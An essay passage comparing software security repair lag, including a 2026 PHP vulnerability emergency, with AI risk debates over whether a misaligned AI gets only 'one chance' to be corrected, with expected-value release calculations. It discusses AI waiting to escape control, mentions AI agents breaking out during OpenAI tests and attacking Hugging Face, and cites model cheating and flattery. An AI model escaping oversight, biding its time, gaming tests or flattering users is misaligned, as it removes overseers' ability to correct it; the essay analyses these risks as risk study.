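Some losses are harder to reverse. Risky Bulletin's *Hacker wipes Romania's entire land registry database* describes an attack that followed a failed extortion attempt. Official websites were offline for a week, so notaries could not record sales and citizens could not get proof of ownership. A registry can recover from this if it keeps a copy the hacker cannot reach. Other harm is permanent. In 2024, a patient in London died after a ransomware attack on a laboratory delayed a blood test, and the hospital later listed the delay among the contributing factors.

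Odlyzko's argument is therefore about society as a whole, which has absorbed its losses even when some victims could not. It also provides little evidence about rare disasters. The 3/n rule for clean tests applies to years as well, so after fifty years without a catastrophe, we can be 95% confident only that the yearly chance is below about 6%, which would still allow one every 17 years on average.

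### The PHP emergency of October 2026

In October 2026, a security emergency in PHP, the language behind about 70% of websites, tested how well people can repair software that is already in wide use. PHP limits how much memory each request may use. If a request reached the limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid. On some servers, this let a stranger run commands without logging in.

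The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that a developer noticed the first signs of the flaw in 2024 while fixing a different one. Nobody then knew how to exploit it. The security team drafted several repairs, but each risked breaking existing programs, giving attackers a new way to crash servers, or forcing changes to many add-ons that other people maintained. The team needed consensus and could not reach it, so work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation called the delay a structural failure.

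On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack on PHP, and OpenAI independently reported the same flaw that day. The PHP Foundation made the repair its top priority. According to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026), the plan was to give the biggest web hosts the fixes privately before releasing them to everyone, because attackers can study a patch to work out what it repairs.

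On 20 October, two days before the planned release, the CVE numbers of this flaw and a related one began circulating online. The PHP team published the patches the next day, 71 days after the August reports. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collected advice from that day, including a suggestion that owners consider taking affected services offline until they could patch them. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation restricted their services. Japan's banks went offline, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026).

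*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October. By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had worked.

In *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, Greig (2026) reported on 29 October that one security firm had seen at least six successful attacks. Another firm described a suspected Chinese campaign that combined the PHP flaws with a Linux flaw to break into servers linked to the US government. More than 22.6 million exposed systems were potentially vulnerable, but in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*, Arghire (2026) found that attackers had compromised some firewalls and no WordPress sites. Nobody had reported the mass break-ins that many had feared.

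Whittaker attributed the small number of break-ins to the private distribution of the patches and to luck, because the flaws were difficult to exploit. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, raised the possibility that the security profession had overreacted. We can't tell from the small number of break-ins whether it did, because the precautions may have kept that number low. The precautions were also a burden, which any estimate of the harm from the security lag should include.

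Other repairs in 2026 went worse. *The cPanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (webhosting.today, 2026) reports that attackers had been exploiting a flaw in cPanel, a program for managing web servers, for about 64 days before any patch or public warning. Searchlight Cyber (2026), the firm that discovered WordPress's SQL injection flaw, reported that attacks began less than two days after WordPress patched it in July. PHP's own repair was incomplete. *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, November 2026) describes a new flaw that gave attackers a similar way in.

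All these repairs were possible because people still controlled the machines. An owner could switch off a server, and the faulty code didn't prevent anyone from replacing it.

### The one-chance claim

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people would lose this control to a superintelligent AI. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes the central passage of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which divides AI development into a period "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people changing its goals, and a period "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work on the first try in the second. Kraus reports that the book's online supplement compares relying on those tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed tests on Earth.

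According to this argument, even a moderately difficult problem could be fatal, because an engineer who normally makes nine mistakes before getting a design right would have to survive all nine.

Barnett and his co-writers founded Mechanize, which works on automating jobs with AI, so they have a commercial interest in the question. They doubt that there is a sharp line between before and after. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar stage. During that stage, the systems could resist correction in some situations but not in others, and developers could learn from the failures. Barnett and his co-writers say OpenAI's models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released models, noticed problems and fixed them.

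Kraus also suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares may be assuming a sudden jump in machine intelligence, like the one between chimpanzees and humans, and that such a jump is far from certain.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that slow growth may not help. If people tried to enslave dragons, they write, the dragons would wait until they were fully grown, however long that took, and then roast their owners. Barnett and colleagues object that nobody can learn how real technologies behave from imaginary animals. But the two sides do need to settle whether a weak AI with bad goals would act on them right away or, like the dragons, wait until it was stronger.

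Suppose that the chance of an AI escaping human control, if it tried, rises gradually from 5% to 95% over several generations of models. If the first model with bad goals tries immediately, it has a 95% chance of failing and giving developers a warning. If models wait until they have a 90% chance of success, the chance of a warning is only 10%, even though capability grew just as slowly.

Waiting has risks for the AI too. While it waited, it would have to behave well in every test, and its developer might replace it with a model that has different goals. An AI that expected these risks would have a reason to act early. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did not wait, which gave OpenAI a warning.

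Developers also have to act on the warnings they get. Kraus thinks the book's fictional takeover depends on a world that hardly reacts. Its AI, Sable, starts a plague that lasts for years, and nobody suspects an AI. He expects that in reality, job losses, scams and other disruptions could alarm the public much earlier. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humanity is not good at responding to shocks. The PHP case gives them some support, because developers saw signs of the flaw in 2024 but finished a repair only after someone demonstrated an attack. A developer who sees a model behave suspiciously may similarly put off an expensive fix because no one has shown that the behaviour is dangerous.

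Staged access can limit the damage from some faults. A developer can give a model to a few customers first, or let it read files before it can change them. A fault that would cost $1 billion a year with every customer using the model might cost about $10 million with 1% of them. But staging is much less useful against a model that behaves well until it has wide access. Limiting customers' access also would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking out in July, because they did so during the company's own tests.

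Barnett and colleagues' most serious criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is that its theory cannot be tested. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the friendliness of current models as weak evidence about their motives, because companies trained them to seem friendly. By the same reasoning, the critics say, a colleague who brings in cookies might be planning to poison everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares do cite misbehaviour by real models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating and ChatGPT's flattery, as signs of alien motives, but the critics answer that these are familiar human faults. One reader of the critics' essay objected that there can be good reasons to expect a danger that appears only in very capable systems.

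The criticism is a good reason to doubt anyone who is nearly certain of doom, but a weaker reason to dismiss the danger, because nobody can safely test the opposite claim either. The models from GPT-1 to GPT-5 improved while all of them were too weak to resist their developers, which is when Yudkowsky and Soares expect corrections to work.

Researchers can test the narrower question of whether safety methods that work on one generation of models keep working on the next. If the methods often failed without warning, the one-chance claim would become more plausible. A long run of successes would count against it, but less strongly if the next model had a new ability to hide its failures.

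### Whether a fault outlives the model

AI developers can replace a faulty model for most of their customers at once, because the model runs on computers they control. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days. The people who maintain PHP don't have this advantage, because their patches have to reach millions of servers with many different owners, some of whom still run old versions of the language.

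Old code can also keep its flaws for decades. *Finding and Exploiting a 21-Year-Old Vulnerability in PHP* (Ryan A., 2026) describes one that Calif's researchers found with the help of AI. By contrast, developers usually retire an AI model within a few years.

A developer loses this advantage if it publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then keep a copy. The developer can publish a better version later, but it cannot make people delete the old one. Most owners of unpatched servers would be glad to have them repaired, but someone who keeps an old model because it will help with a crime would not want it fixed.

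Replacing a hosted model may not remove the fault either, because new models often share training data and methods with earlier ones. Suppose a developer trains a model on programming exercises, some of which have faulty tests that reward cheating. If the developer replaces the model but reuses the exercises, the new model may learn to cheat too.

If each generation of models has *n* new faults and inherits a share *s* of the previous generation's faults, the number per model eventually settles at

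n / (1 − s)

If each model generation adds 100 new faults and inherits none, every model has 100. If half of a model's faults carry over to the next generation, the total levels off at 200, and if 90% carry over, it levels off at 1,000. Replacing models often therefore prevents a buildup of faults similar to vulnerability debt only if developers also remove the causes of the faults.

The causes of a model's faults are hard to find. PHP's developers struggled to repair a flaw even though they could trace it to particular code. If a model lies, the cause might be its training data, a badly chosen reward, or a side effect of learning something else. Developers can retrain the model against the lies they have noticed, but their tests may not show whether it has become more honest or now lies only in situations the tests don't cover. Going back to an earlier version avoids this problem only if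 that version lacks the fault.

Ordinary faults in a hosted model are probably still easier to repair than faults in PHP, because the model's operator can replace it quickly. That would not help if the model could prevent its own replacement.

### The same lag with a different loss

Whether to release a powerful AI before making it safe depends heavily on whether the possible loss has a limit. Suppose making it safe would take two years. Releasing it now would bring society $1 trillion a year in benefits that it would otherwise have to wait for. Ordinary failures would cost $200 billion a year, and people could recover from all of them. Over two years, society would gain $2 trillion and lose $400 billion, so accepting the lag in safety would be worth $1.6 trillion. This calculation illustrates Odlyzko's argument.

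We can also include a small yearly chance that the AI kills everyone. If we value each of eight billion lives at $1 million, far less than American regulators use, the loss from that outcome would be $8,000 trillion, without counting future generations.

| Yearly chance of irreversible loss | Expected irreversible loss over two years | Net value of releasing early |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1.6 trillion |
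| 1 in 100,000 | $0.16 trillion | $1.44 trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1.6 trillion | $0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $16 trillion | −$14.4 trillion |

The lag is two years in every row. If *b* is the yearly benefit, *c* the yearly cost of ordinary failures, *p* the yearly chance of irreversible loss and *V* the size of that loss, releasing early pays when

b − c > pV

The length of the lag doesn't affect which side of the comparison is larger, because when the probabilities are small it multiplies both sides equally. A shorter lag therefore reduces a net loss without turning it into a net gain.

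Nobody knows *p*. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once told a journalist that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Pope put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 5%. If a two-year wait lowered Pope's figure only to 4.9%, it would prevent an expected loss of $8 trillion, five times the cost of waiting. Someone who thinks the danger is below one in 10,000 a year would release the AI. Experience cannot settle the matter, because we would need about 30,000 years without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the yearly chance was that low.

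Critics can reasonably object that multiplying a guessed probability by an enormous loss will justify almost any delay. The calculation also leaves out people who would die because a treatment AI could have found came two years late. If early release saved a million lives a year, valued at $1 million each like the others, the break-even chance would rise from one in 10,000 to about one in 4,400.

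The calculation also assumes that two years of work would remove the whole danger. If the work removed only a tenth of it, waiting would be worthwhile only if the yearly chance were above one in 1,000. And if one developer waited while its rivals released equally dangerous systems, the wait might remove almost none of the danger.
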